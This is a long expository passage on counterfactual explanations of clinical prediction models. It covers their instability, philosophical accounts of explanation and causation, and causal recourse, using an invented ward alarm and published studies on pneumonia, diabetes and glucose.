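One source of instability is the model's behaviour in regions where its training data contained no patients. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) compares two kinds of model trained on the same flower measurements. Both were 78 per cent accurate, but their predictions differed in areas with little or no training data. One model's output changed suddenly in small pockets, and the other made doubtful predictions across a large region far from any real flower.

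A search for the nearest input that changes the model's output can easily land in such a pocket. Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a real, correctly classified training case and the model's output stays the same along that path. An unjustified counterfactual depends on a quirk of the model. They write that for a physician, an explanation with no basis in existing medical cases would be "conceptually useless, if not very dangerous".

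The test by Laugel and colleagues scatters artificial cases around the case in question, as far out as the nearest real case from the other class. It keeps the artificial cases that the model puts in that other class and groups those that lie close together. If a group doesn't connect to any real case even after the test widens its search, the counterfactuals in it are unjustified. In a simple artificial data set, the test found such a group in a model that was 98 per cent accurate. Laugel and colleagues report a high risk of unjustified counterfactuals on several other data sets and found that most of the methods they examined did not distinguish them from justified ones.

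Pockets can occur in models that add up many decision trees, such as eCARTv5, but not in the invented alarm, where a single straight line separates alerts from non-alerts. Copying from real patients only partly solves the problem. FACE returns a complete real case, but CoMTE mixes the patient's data with a donor's, and the mixture could still fall into a pocket.

### Small changes in the data

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can create instability. They trained a model together with a small, fixed alteration of the input. A search that began from a person's real data found a distant counterfactual, while one that began from the slightly altered data found a much closer one. In one example, the alteration added half a year to the ages of male loan applicants. An auditor who used the real data would have seen that men and women needed similarly large changes to get a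 loan, while the bank could quietly offer the men a smaller change.

The trick worked on loan and crime data against four hill-climbing methods, including DiCE and the original method of Wachter and colleagues. It made the favoured group's counterfactuals 2 to 20 times closer, with no loss of accuracy.

A hospital has less reason to fear this particular fraud, although a company could use it to hide unequal treatment of patient groups. More generally, a model's accuracy doesn't show whether its explanations will change with trivial differences in the input, such as half a year of age or one miscounted breath. But these models were deliberately built to give unstable explanations, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary models do. In Slack and colleagues' illustration, an ordinary model gave similar counterfactuals before and after a small change to the input.

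They found that using a simpler model, letting the search change fewer inputs, and adding random noise to its starting point each partly remedied the problem. Noise makes manipulation harder but can make repeated runs return different explanations. For the alarm, the three candidates in the table have scaled distances of 0.50, 0.53 and 0.60, so a search that stopped slightly early could return any of them. A developer can fix the random seed so that the clinician sees the same explanation on every run, but the choice among the three would be just as arbitrary.

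### When the hospital updates the model

Hospitals retrain models as patients and treatments change. Suppose that retraining moves the alarm's intercept from −7 to −6.9 and leaves both weights alone. Neither counterfactual now prevents the alert, since the patient's risk is 0.321 at a respiratory rate of 25 and 0.314 at a lactate of 2.4. Such a small update can undo them both because the search was designed to stop just past the threshold.

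This can seriously harm a loan applicant, who may have spent a year raising her income to a figure that the bank no longer accepts. The ward patient's explanation concerns an alert that has already sounded, and it remains true of the version that raised it. The danger is that staff have learned what to expect from the old version, so a nurse who expects no alert at a rate of 25 will misjudge the new one.

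Even without an update, the explanation depends on which of several good models the hospital bought. Researchers call this model multiplicity, and Laugel and colleagues' two flower models are an example. Suppose another company's alarm has the formula −7 + 0.10 × respiratory rate + 1.2 × lactate and is just as accurate on the ward's past patients. It also raises an alert for this patient, with a risk of 0.35. But by the scaled distance, its nearest counterfactual is a lactate of 2.7, whereas the original alarm's is a respiratory rate of 25. Both explanations are true of their own models, but neither establishes why the patient is at risk.

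The simplest way to keep an explanation valid after retraining is to add a safety margin. If the original software had continued to a respiratory rate of 24, where the risk was 0.27, the explanation would still have held after the update, when the risk was 0.29. Isa and colleagues credit Hamman and colleagues (2023) with a formal account of this kind of stability, in which counterfactuals are more stable where the model is confident. With a margin, however, the explanation no longer gives the smallest sufficient change, and a nurse could wrongly infer that a rate of 25 would have set off the original alarm.

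*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes reporting a region of stability along with the counterfactual. For a decision tree, this region is the set of inputs that reach the same leaf, the final box of the tree, and so get the same output. The card also describes the other people for whom the same change would work. For the original alarm, an equivalent statement would be that there is no alert at any respiratory rate up to 25 as long as lactate is no higher than 3.0. A nurse could use that statement even if someone had miscounted a breath.

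For a single tree, the region is easy to read from the tree. In a model that adds up hundreds of trees, inputs that share a leaf in one tree may fall in different leaves of another, so a program has to work out a region in which the total stays on the same side of the threshold. The region describes only the current version of the model, so the hospital would have to recompute it after an update. The hospital could also rerun a sample of old counterfactuals then to find out how many still hold.

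## What does a counterfactual show about the model's reasons?

Anyone who can run the model can check whether a counterfactual is true of it. They enter the altered record and see if the alert disappears.

An explanation taken from a simplified stand-in model offers no such assurance. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) give an example in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*. A neural network put the probability that a certain person earned more than $50,000 at 0.26. An equation fitted to the network's behaviour around that person predicted that the probability would be 0.61 if the person were married. The network itself returned 0.57 for the altered record. The difference is small, but with a decision threshold of 0.60, the equation would have wrongly predicted that being married would change the decision.

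This advantage comes from checking the counterfactual against the model, and the if-then form alone does not provide it. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) notes that some programs derive their counterfactuals from a local approximation of the model, so those counterfactuals are not guaranteed to hold for the original model.

A counterfactual that passes the check meets the requirement of fidelity, at least for the one altered patient it describes, but the check does not measure how much the counterfactual explains.

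### Woodward's account of explanation

Philosophers of science once held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the circumstances. White and d'Avila Garcez repeat a well-known counterexample. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, and John Jones regularly takes them, so he avoids pregnancy. The deduction is valid, but it does not explain the result, because an explanation has to identify causes and the pills do not cause the result.

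James Woodward's influential 2003 account defines causes through interventions. An intervention changes one variable without affecting the result by any other route. Making a patient run upstairs is a poor intervention on her respiratory rate, because running also raises lactate. Typing a different respiratory rate into a program is a clean intervention. One variable is a direct cause of another if some intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed.

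For Woodward, an explanation states the variables' actual values and gives a generalisation, such as an equation, that yields the right result for those values and for at least some others. The generalisation lets people answer what-if questions. By this standard, the invented alarm's formula, together with the patient's respiratory rate of 28 and lactate of 3, explains the alert completely.

A counterfactual answers a single what-if question and leaves out the equation behind the answer. White and d'Avila Garcez therefore call such explanations "at best, shallow". In their example, Mr Jones earns $32,000 and learns that he would have got a loan if he earned $35,000. He can't tell whether a pay rise has no effect until his income reaches exactly $35,000, or whether $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. He doesn't learn how much each cause matters, what shape its effect has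 or how the causes interact, and the counterfactual may omit some important causes. White and d'Avila Garcez add that physicists would hardly accept a list of counterfactuals in place of the governing equation.

A single counterfactual can likewise be true of ward alarms that follow different rules. "Had the respiratory rate been 25 instead of 28, there would have been no alert" is true of the invented alarm. It would also be true of an alarm that ignores lactate and sounds at any rate of 26 or more, and of a badly built one that sounds only between 26 and 30. A nurse who had read only that sentence would not know that the badly built alarm stays silent for a patient breathing 35 times a minute.

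White and d'Avila Garcez recommend giving both the counterfactuals and an equation. Their program, CLEAR, produced the equation in the income example. It runs the model on many altered versions of a person's record, fits an equation to the results, and reports how far the equation's predictions for the counterfactuals are from the model's own. For a complex model, the equation is again a simplified stand-in, so the reader learns more about the model than from counterfactuals alone, but not all of it is certain. The equation may also contain terms that few clinicians could interpret. White and d'Avila Garcez suggest showing it to data scientists and telling a bank customer only which inputs had the most influence. A nurse who got the customer's version would have something close to an attribution.

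### One necessary fact out of two

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, also starts from Woodward but is more favorable to counterfactuals. He is concerned with the causes of the model's output, not of the patient's condition. He distinguishes causal understanding from the mere feeling of understanding. A person has partial causal understanding if she correctly identifies at least one cause of the output, and full causal understanding if she identifies all of them and mistakes nothing else for a cause.

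Suppose a new alarm sounds only if the respiratory rate is above 24 and lactate is above 2. The patient, with 28 and 3, sets it off. Measured in the ward's standard deviations, lowering the rate to 24 is a change of 0.67 and lowering lactate to 2 is a change of 1.0, so the software returns the smaller change: "Had the respiratory rate been 24 instead of 28, there would have been no alert." The clinician learns one cause of the alert from this sentence, but she can't tell from it that the lactate level was just as necessary.

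Baron's argument generalises this result:

1. A valid counterfactual changes one input or a group of inputs, leaves the others alone, and gets a different output. The changed input or group therefore passes Woodward's test for a cause.
2. So a valid counterfactual always contains some genuine causal information about the model. Baron calls this guarantee basic causal certification.
3. Complete causal certification would guarantee that the explanation leaves out no cause.
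4. The usual search keeps only the nearest counterfactuals, but Woodward's test takes no account of distance. An input that would change the output only after a larger change is still a cause, and the search can miss it.
5. The usual search therefore can't provide complete certification, even though it will sometimes happen to find every cause.

Causes missing from an explanation matter most to someone who wants to contest a decision. Baron imagines a loan applicant who suspects that the bank's model used his race. A dishonest bank could choose a distance measure that always treats a change of race as larger than a change of income or debt. Race would then never appear in an explanation, however much it influenced the model. Showing several counterfactuals makes such an omission less likely but doesn't rule it out.

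Baron's first step can count irrelevant inputs as part of a cause when a counterfactual changes several inputs at once. He calls an input part of a cause if it can't change the output alone but can do so together with others. Suppose the ward's records include a bed number, which the alarm doesn't use. A counterfactual that lowered the respiratory rate to 24 and moved the patient to another bed would be valid, and by Baron's definition the bed number would be part of a cause. The guarantee holds for individual inputs only if the software has checked that restoring any of them to its original value would bring the alert back.

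### When either fact is enough

If the alarm instead sounds when the respiratory rate is above 24 OR lactate is above 2, lowering only one value does not end the alert for the same patient. The nearest counterfactual has to lower both.

| | Alert needs both findings | Either finding is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest changes that end the alert | Rate to 24, or lactate to 2 | Rate to 24 and lactate to 2 together |
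| Findings that guarantee the alert | Both together | Either one |
| If a recount shows that the rate was really 20 | The alarm should not have sounded | The alert stands because of lactate |

The counterfactual includes too few findings under the AND rule and both findings under the OR rule, but in the second case the clinician may wrongly think the alarm needed both. If she counts the breaths again and gets 20, she might dismiss the alert even though the lactate alone justifies it under the rule. Testing one input at a time would be even more misleading under the OR rule, because it would suggest that neither finding mattered.

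Philosophers call this overdetermination. Their standard example is two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. White, Ngan and colleagues (2023) think it may be common in machine learning, for instance when several patches of a chest X-ray are each enough for a diagnosis of fluid around the lungs. Their program, described in *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, generates a healthy-looking version of the X-ray, swaps patches between the two images and records how the classifier responds. It then fits an equation to the responses and lists the patches that suffice on their own. On chest X-rays, the program located the relevant areas better than established methods by an average of 27 per cent, on a measure that the team devised.

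White and colleagues argue that counterfactuals without an equation fail to reveal overdetermination. That is true of a single counterfactual, but a complete set would reveal it, as follows from a proof by Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. The proof concerns two kinds of minimal sets of inputs. A "why" set guarantees the output as long as its inputs keep their values, and a "why not" set can change the output if its inputs take other values. Every "why" set shares at least one input with every "why not" set, because otherwise the output could change while everything that guarantees it stayed in place.

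Someone who has all the sets of one kind can therefore work out all the sets of the other. Under the AND rule, the respiratory rate alone and lactate alone are the "why not" sets. The smallest set that overlaps with both is the pair, so the two findings together guaranteed the alert. Under the OR rule, the pair is the only "why not" set, so either finding alone was enough to guarantee it.

Baron's remedy is to give users two lists. The first contains every cause, whether an input that can change the output on its own or a group of inputs that can do so only together, with an assurance that there are no others. Users could search it like a database. The second contains ordinary counterfactuals, chosen for practical usefulness. The clinician would have learned about lactate from the first list under either rule.

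The list may be impossible to compile for a realistic model. The ward model that Brown and colleagues explained has 55 inputs, which form about 36 quadrillion groups, and each group can take many combinations of values. Baron acknowledges that nobody has shown the computation to be feasible. The list would also be cluttered, because Woodward's test counts an input as a cause even if it changes the output only at a value no living patient could have.

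The 2026 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues offers a more modest improvement. Their software uses logical and mathematical solvers instead of trying every combination. It returns the inputs to change and any that must keep their actual values, and guarantees the new output whatever values the other inputs take. For the AND alarm, it would return no alert at a respiratory rate of 24, whatever the lactate. For the original weighted alarm, it would return no alert at a rate of 25 as long as lactate stays at 3.0. A reader would then know whether the counterfactual depends on lactate, but still wouldn't have a list of all the causes. The team found the method practical on neural networks and on tree ensembles such as eCARTv5.

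### Is this a scientific explanation?

Durán (2021) argued for a demanding standard of explanation in medical AI in *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)*, published the same year that he and Jongsma defended relying on opaque systems with a good record. A scientific explanation must make clear what needs explaining, what does the explaining and how the two are related. It must also suit the people who receive it and their situation. Durán doesn't commit to any one theory of explanation, including Woodward's. He objects that people have long treated classifications as explanations, which would include telling a doctor that the model put her patient in the high-risk group.

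The two positions are compatible, because a doctor can be justified in believing an output that nobody has explained to her. But under Durán's standard, we have to ask what a counterfactual is supposed to explain. If it is the alert, all the elements of an explanation are present, since the input values explain the alert through the output's dependence on them. This explanation is true but incomplete. If it is the patient's condition, the counterfactual doesn't explain it at all. A doctor who learns that a breathing rate of 25 would not have triggered the alert can't tell from this why the patient is breathing fast.

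Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, doubts that scientific explanation is a realistic goal for neural networks. He is responding to the philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who propose to explain an output by deducing it from the input and the network's weights, treating the weights as natural laws. Páez replies that laws are general, whereas the weights describe one purpose-built program, and that nobody can understand how an input affects the output through so many layers. He also says that people can't verify the weights, which goes too far, since a developer can read them from a file, even though understanding them is difficult.

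Páez would rather aim for understanding, which he judges by how successfully a person uses the system. A true counterfactual may not provide even that, as the AND alarm shows. A nurse who has learned only that a breathing rate of 24 would have prevented the alert will expect another alert when the next patient breathes 28 times a minute, but the alarm will not go off if his lactate is 1.5.

Explanation methods may be more useful in research than in patient care. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that the outputs of these methods can contribute to scientific understanding when they are suitably embedded in research. A researcher who finds that a model depends on an unexpected blood value can design a study to find out why, but a doctor on duty has to decide before anyone could run that study.

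### Does a model have reasons?

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) want software to explain its recommendations by giving reasons, as doctors usually do. They distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone acts on, whether or not they are true. For example, someone may eat spinach for its iron even though it is a poor source of iron. In software, a motivating reason is any information that plays the right part in producing the recommendation, and the software doesn't need to be aware of it.

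Baum and colleagues' argument starts from responsibility. In their example, Herbert, a personnel manager, thinks an applicant called April belongs among the top three, but a hiring system leaves her out. Without the system's reasons, he can't tell whether its ranking reflects something he missed or a bias against her. Following the system or overruling it would therefore be arbitrary, and he couldn't take full responsibility for either choice. They concede that a known track record may sometimes be enough to decide between the two. If Herbert does have the reasons, he can find out whether his assessment differs from the system's on the facts or on what the facts support.

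Baum and colleagues think a counterfactual serves this purpose badly. Suppose Herbert reads that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale to admit her. The system may have counted the bribe against April's character, or it may only have stopped counting her place at Yale in her favour. In the second case the bribe is what Baum and colleagues call a disabler, a fact that cancels a reason for recommending April without being a reason against it. Herbert might accept one of these uses of the bribe and reject the other, but the counterfactual is the same for both.

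A doctor could face the same ambiguity if told that a model would have predicted sepsis had the patient not taken salbutamol, the inhaled drug that can itself raise lactate. The model may sensibly be treating the drug as a disabler, so that the high lactate no longer counts as a sign of sepsis. But it may have learned to treat salbutamol as evidence against sepsis, perhaps because most of the patients who used it had asthma attacks. It would then also underestimate the risk for a feverish patient with normal lactate who uses an inhaler. Further what-if questions can resolve the ambiguity, but only if someone thinks to ask them. For example, they could change the lactate in the record to a normal value and run the model with and without the drug. If the drug still lowers the predicted risk, the model isn't treating it only as a disabler.

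Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends talk of a model's reasons on practical grounds. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, treating a thing as if it had beliefs and goals because that makes its behaviour easier to predict. People do this with chess computers. Zerilli applies it to a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs. The explanation "It believes that snow indicates a wolf" is short, predicts the network's mistakes, and is enough for someone to reject its reasoning. Zerilli doesn't claim that the network literally has beliefs. He argues that such explanations are often good enough for judging a machine's decision, just as we can judge a town councillor's decision without scanning their brain.

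Zerilli judges an explanation by whether it is brief and predicts what the model will do. Counterfactuals are brief, but how well they predict depends on the model. For the AND alarm, the counterfactual predicts badly as soon as lactate changes. Zerilli also accepts that knowing a model's reason may not be enough to judge its decision when the reason is a counterintuitive correlation that existing knowledge can't explain.

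Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects the idea that such explanations give a model's reasons. On one family of theories, a motivating reason is a state that causes or disposes someone to act, together with an attitude that it counts in favour of the act. Graff finds it unclear how anything inside an opaque model could amount to such an attitude. On the other family, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's point of view. The explainer must then be able to say why the decision-maker thought the consideration mattered, which presupposes recognisable concerns and beliefs that opaque models don't have. Graff prefers to treat the explanations as causal and warns that talk of reasons could create false expectations and lead to overreliance.

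This disagreement is partly about words, since Baum and colleagues define a motivating reason loosely enough for software to have one. But the words affect what a clinician expects. If a doctor asks a colleague why a patient's lactate worries him, he can answer that the tissues may be short of oxygen, and she can dispute that. If she asks why lactate affects the invented alarm, the only answer is that its formula multiplies lactate by 0.8. Graff's causal description is therefore safer for counterfactuals. Baum and colleagues are still right that a clinician who disagrees with a model's output needs to know how each fact contributed to it.

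### Is it evidence that the output is correct?

Knowing what would change an output is not in itself evidence that the output is correct. Of every 100 eCARTv5 scores at or above 93, about 9 preceded a death or a transfer to intensive care within a day. Software might well find a valid counterfactual for each of the 100 scores, in which case validity would not distinguish those 9 from the other 91.

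Software computes a counterfactual from only the patient's record and the model. Two patients with identical records get the same alert and the same counterfactual, even if one deteriorates that night and the other goes home in the morning.

If only a very large drop in the respiratory rate would end the invented alarm's alert, the estimated risk is far above the threshold. The alert may then seem especially certain. The distance from the threshold matters if the model's risk estimates are accurate, but the risk score already contains that information.

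A counterfactual can still affect how much a doctor should trust an output when she has information that the model lacks. If she has recounted a patient's breaths and found that the chart is wrong, the counterfactual can show her that the error matters to the alert, but her own count is the evidence against the alert.

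## What does a counterfactual show about the patient?

If a nurse enters a breathing rate of 25 instead of 28 into the invented alarm, the alert stops but the patient is just as ill. To learn anything about the patient from this, the nurse would also need to know why the patient is breathing fast and what else would change if the breathing slowed, and the alarm's formula contains neither fact.

Suppose the patient has an infection of severity S, and that on this ward severity determines both findings:

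respiratory rate = 16 + 4 × S

lactate = 1 + (2/3) × S

Her severity S is 3, which produces the breathing rate of 28 and the lactate of 3.0 in her record. Suppose also that her danger, her real chance of deteriorating, depends on S alone. The alarm has no measurement of S, but it works for untreated patients because breathing rate and lactate both rise with the infection.

| Action | Severity | Respiratory rate | Lactate | Model's risk | Alert | Danger |
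|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 28 | 3.00 | 0.40 | Yes | Unchanged |
| Sedative | 3 | 25 | 3.00 | 0.299 | No | Unchanged |
| Treatment of the infection | 2 | 24 | 2.33 | 0.18 | No | Lower |

A sedative that slowed her breathing to 25 would make her record match the counterfactual. The alert would stop, but she would be in as much danger as before. A real patient could be in more danger, because fast breathing helps clear acid from the blood. Treatment that lowered S to 2 would also stop the alert, and her condition would improve.

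No severity produces a rate of 25 together with a lactate of 3.0. If her breathing slowed to 25 because the infection was easing, S would be 2.25 and her lactate 2.5. The counterfactual therefore describes a patient whose breathing has slowed for some reason other than recovery. It also overstates how far her breathing would have to slow during treatment to end the alert. The alert would end at a rate of 26.4, because her lactate would have fallen to 2.73 by then.

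A predictive model learns what usually accompanies a respiratory rate of 25. Among untreated patients, that is a milder infection. Among patients whose rate a doctor has set at 25 with a sedative, the infection can be as severe as it was before the sedative. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the two probabilities of danger are P(danger | rate = 25) and P(danger | do(rate = 25)). *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) describes Pearl's "ladder of causation", which has association on the lowest step, intervention on the next, and claims about what would have happened on the highest. Despite its name, a counterfactual explanation of a predictive model belongs on the lowest step, because the model has learned only associations.

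Clinicians can easily miss this when the explanation fits what they know. In an example from *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post by CHAI, a research hub on causality in health care, a model generates a sepsis alert, and an explanation lists low blood pressure as the main factor. The explanation establishes only that the model used the blood pressure, but a doctor will naturally conclude, perhaps correctly, that sepsis has made it drop.

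### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, an American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one of the systems, which produced readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care and did well there.

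The project's neural networks were more accurate, but the researchers assumed that they had also learned that asthma was protective. The researchers knew several ways to correct this rule, but they couldn't tell what other rules of this kind the networks had learned. They therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the same rule about asthma, but they could correct it by changing the weight.

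More data would not have helped. Suppose that 25 per cent of asthmatic patients with pneumonia would die at home, that 8 per cent die in intensive care, and that 11 per cent of all pneumonia patients die. If every asthmatic patient in the records went to intensive care, the records reflect only the 8 per cent death rate. A larger collection would give a more precise estimate of that rate, but would still not show how many would die at home.

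For a patient without asthma, a model trained on those records could give the valid counterfactual that it would have put her in the low-risk group if she had had asthma. The danger is to patients who do have asthma, whom the hospital might send home because of their low risk scores. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls a model with this pattern good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer needs to predict outcomes under the usual care, whereas a doctor deciding on admission may be about to change that care.

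Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the records of 14,199 of these patients using a newer kind of model, which adds up a separate curve for each input and a few for pairs of inputs. It was slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tried, and people could read every curve. Asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The team suspected that those patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, and proposed to investigate before removing or redrawing the curves. Deciding whether to change a curve takes medical knowledge, because a protective disease and a well-treated one look the same in the records.

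Another curve was for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. The data set recorded a 0 when staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. The model predicted a lower risk for those patients, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well. A counterfactual could therefore lower a patient's predicted risk by changing a high result to 0, which in practice would mean not doing the test.

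This happened with a model anyone could inspect. Caruana and colleagues warn that its curves rest on correlations and that some would change if the team added or removed other inputs. They add that people may be tempted to read the curves as causal because the model is easy to understand.

### Target values for preventing diabetes

Some researchers nevertheless offer counterfactuals as goals for treatment. Lenatti, Carlevaro and colleagues (2022), in *A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations*, wanted to tell people at high risk of type 2 diabetes the smallest changes that would move them to low risk. They used the Canadian primary care records of 2,791 patients who later developed the disease and 2,791 who did not. Each record had ten values, including age, fasting blood sugar, body mass index (BMI), blood pressure and several blood fats, mostly averaged over readings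 taken at least a year before the diagnosis or the last visit.

Their classifier draws a closed region around each group of patients. For a high-risk patient, the software samples 10,000 points in the low-risk region and returns the nearest one that lies outside the high-risk region. It keeps age, sex and existing hypertension fixed. Since moving a patient just inside the boundary might give little protection, the team also built a stricter version with a smaller low-risk region.

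Every counterfactual from both versions was valid, as expected, because the software searches only the low-risk region. The classifiers performed much less well. The original classified only 59 per cent of the test patients correctly. In the stricter version, roughly one in six patients classed as low-risk went on to develop diabetes, compared with half of the whole sample.

The team then asked seven clinicians, one of them an endocrinologist, to assess some of the targets. For a 63-year-old woman with hypertension, the software proposed lowering her fasting blood sugar from 6.2 to 4.5 mmol/L, her BMI from 28.7 to 25 and her systolic blood pressure from 133 to 114. It also proposed lowering her HDL, often called "good" cholesterol, from 1.1 to 0.8 mmol/L, although the paper gives more than 1.3 as optimal for women and elsewhere counts a rise in HDL as an improvement. All seven agreed that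 her targets were reasonable.

The clinicians were more critical of the advice for a severely obese man, which was to lower his BMI from 44.1 to 40. Three of the seven disagreed with his targets, mainly because he would lose too little weight to reduce his risk. Clinicians can evidently catch advice that falls short of what they would recommend themselves. But they accepted a target that moved HDL in the wrong direction, perhaps because the better-known values beside it all improved. They were also poor at estimating risk from such figures. Four rated the risk of an 84-year-old woman as minor, although she developed diabetes within a year.

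Lenatti and colleagues did not change any patient's values to see whether diabetes became less likely, and they leave the causal relationships between the inputs to future research. Yet they imagine a doctor recommending a plan to reach the targets and seeing the patient repeatedly until the classifier puts her in the low-risk group, which would check the advice against the same model that produced it.

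Much of the advice is still sensible. Large trials have shown that diet and exercise programmes prevent or delay type 2 diabetes in people at high risk, which gives a doctor good reason to recommend that the woman lose weight. But the trials don't show that she becomes safe at a BMI of exactly 25, and they certainly don't support lowering her HDL.

### A perfect score for advice about lunch

*LLM-Powered Prediction of Hyperglycemia and Discovery of Behavioral Treatment Pathways* (Mamun, Arefeen and colleagues, 2025) presents GlucoLens, which predicts whether a person's blood glucose will rise too high after lunch. The data came from ten adults with full-time jobs who wore glucose sensors and activity monitors and ate restaurant lunches of known nutritional content. One participant's glucose went too high after a lunch with 1 gram of fibre, on a day with about 9 minutes of stepping. According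 to the counterfactuals, either 5 grams of fibre or 39 minutes of stepping would have kept it normal.

Every counterfactual that Mamun and colleagues evaluated changed the model's prediction. They take this perfect validity, together with other scores such as the small number of changed inputs, to indicate "strong potential for clinical validity". The scores can't support that conclusion, because all the outcomes are the model's predictions and nobody ate the alternative lunch to test them.

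The model also had only 159 data points. Its accuracy was 79 per cent in ordinary cross-validation, in which the same person's lunches can appear in both the training and the test data. For people not in the training data, accuracy was 60 per cent. This rose to 69 per cent when the team added synthetic training data and two examples from each new person.

A separate analysis of the model found that more standing time raised the predicted risk of high glucose. A counterfactual search could therefore produce advice for an office worker to stand less, even though the researchers had spent two weeks prompting each participant to stand more.

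Those prompts were part of an experiment. After an ordinary week, participants were prompted to stand more for two weeks and to move more for two weeks, in random order. The team could have compared glucose levels in the two periods to test whether moving works better than standing. The paper instead uses the records to train a prediction model, which also learns from differences that nobody randomised. For example, someone may have walked more on days when they slept well or had less work.

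Mamun and colleagues support the advice about fibre and exercise with earlier research, and that research is a much better reason to follow the advice than the validity score is. They say that the suggested changes still need clinical trials. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they write that the explanations have shown that a regulated diet and more physical activity can avoid hyperglycaemia.

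### Adding causes to the search

With better causal knowledge, a counterfactual could in principle show what would happen to the patient as well as what would change the model's output. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a loan applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The bank grants a loan when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. According to an ordinary counterfactual, she would need to earn $100,000 or save another $5,000. But if people in her position save 30 per cent of what they earn, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because her savings would then rise to $28,000. Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the least demanding action instead of the altered record closest to the original, and use causal equations to calculate everything the action would change.

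If the ward could measure severity, the calculation for the patient with the infection would have three steps:

1. Work out what is peculiar to the patient. The invented patient fits the equations exactly. Another patient with a severity of 3 might breathe 30 times a minute, perhaps because he is anxious, and the calculation keeps his two extra breaths.
2. Replace the equation for the variable that the doctor acts on. Here, treatment sets S at 2.
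3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. The invented patient's rate becomes 24 and the anxious patient's 26, and lactate becomes 2.33 for both.

The method also distinguishes values that someone can change directly from values that change only as a result of something else. Lactate is mostly the second kind, since doctors lower it by treating whatever raised it. Drugs often add to the body's own regulation without replacing it. Karimi and colleagues give the example of insulin, which a doctor can add to a patient's blood without switching off the mechanisms that control its level.

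To calculate the result for an individual, the software needs the correct equation for every causal link, in a form that lets it work backwards to what is particular to the patient. There must also be no hidden common causes. The ward alarm fails this condition because severity causes both findings and is not recorded. Most hospital data will have similar gaps.

Even with perfect equations, the method guarantees only that the prediction will change. The sedative changes it by setting the respiratory rate at 25, which ends the alert. Lactate stays at 3.0 because nothing else in the example depends on the respiratory rate.

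König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, object to this. In their example, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough could get in by taking cough drops, which would change the prediction but not the infection. König and colleagues therefore restrict the software to actions that affect the causes of the real condition and are likely enough to improve it, such as vaccination rather than cough drops. On the ward, the software would still suggest treating the infection, but would no longer suggest the sedative.

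Their method has two versions. The version for individuals requires the full causal equations. The version for groups requires only a correct causal diagram, again with no hidden common causes, and estimates the average effect for people who share the characteristics that the action doesn't change. König and colleagues report that, given correct causal knowledge, the method improved the real state as well as the prediction on wholly or partly synthetic data. In medicine, that knowledge is usually hard to obtain, and a hospital that knew every cause of deterioration and the size of its effect would have little need for a counterfactual explanation when choosing a treatment.

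König and colleagues also distinguish two uses of counterfactuals that matter to clinicians. An explanation that helps someone contest a decision must accurately reflect the model, whereas a recommendation must do so for the real-world process.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* that most methods still aim only to change the prediction. They add that bad advice can also make the model less reliable. If loan applicants improve their scores by opening dummy credit card accounts, the scores become less accurate, the bank has to retrain the model, and the old advice stops working. Similarly, if doctors on a ward routinely sedated patients to end alerts, slow breathing would no longer indicate a mild infection, and the alarm would miss more patients in danger. Avasarala and colleagues propose designing the model and the advice together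 so that people gain less from such tricks. Their method assumes a linear model and known causal links, and they tested it on credit data.

### Diagnosis by imagined cures

Causal counterfactuals have had more success in diagnosis. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, argue that most diagnostic programs are flawed because they rank diseases by their probability given the patient's symptoms and history, whereas a doctor wants to know which disease is causing the symptoms. An elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue may well have emphysema, but it probably isn't causing those symptoms.

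For each disease, Richens and colleagues calculate the expected disablement, which is the number of the patient's symptoms that would be expected to disappear if only that disease were cured. Suppose the smoker has an 80 per cent chance of emphysema and a 30 per cent chance of angina. Suppose also that emphysema can't cause any of his three symptoms, and that angina, if he has it, is the only cause of all three. Curing emphysema would remove none of them, so its score is 0. The score for angina is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The causal ranking therefore puts angina first, even though emphysema is more probable. A second measure, expected sufficiency, counts the symptoms that would remain if every other possible cause were gone, and it gave almost identical results.

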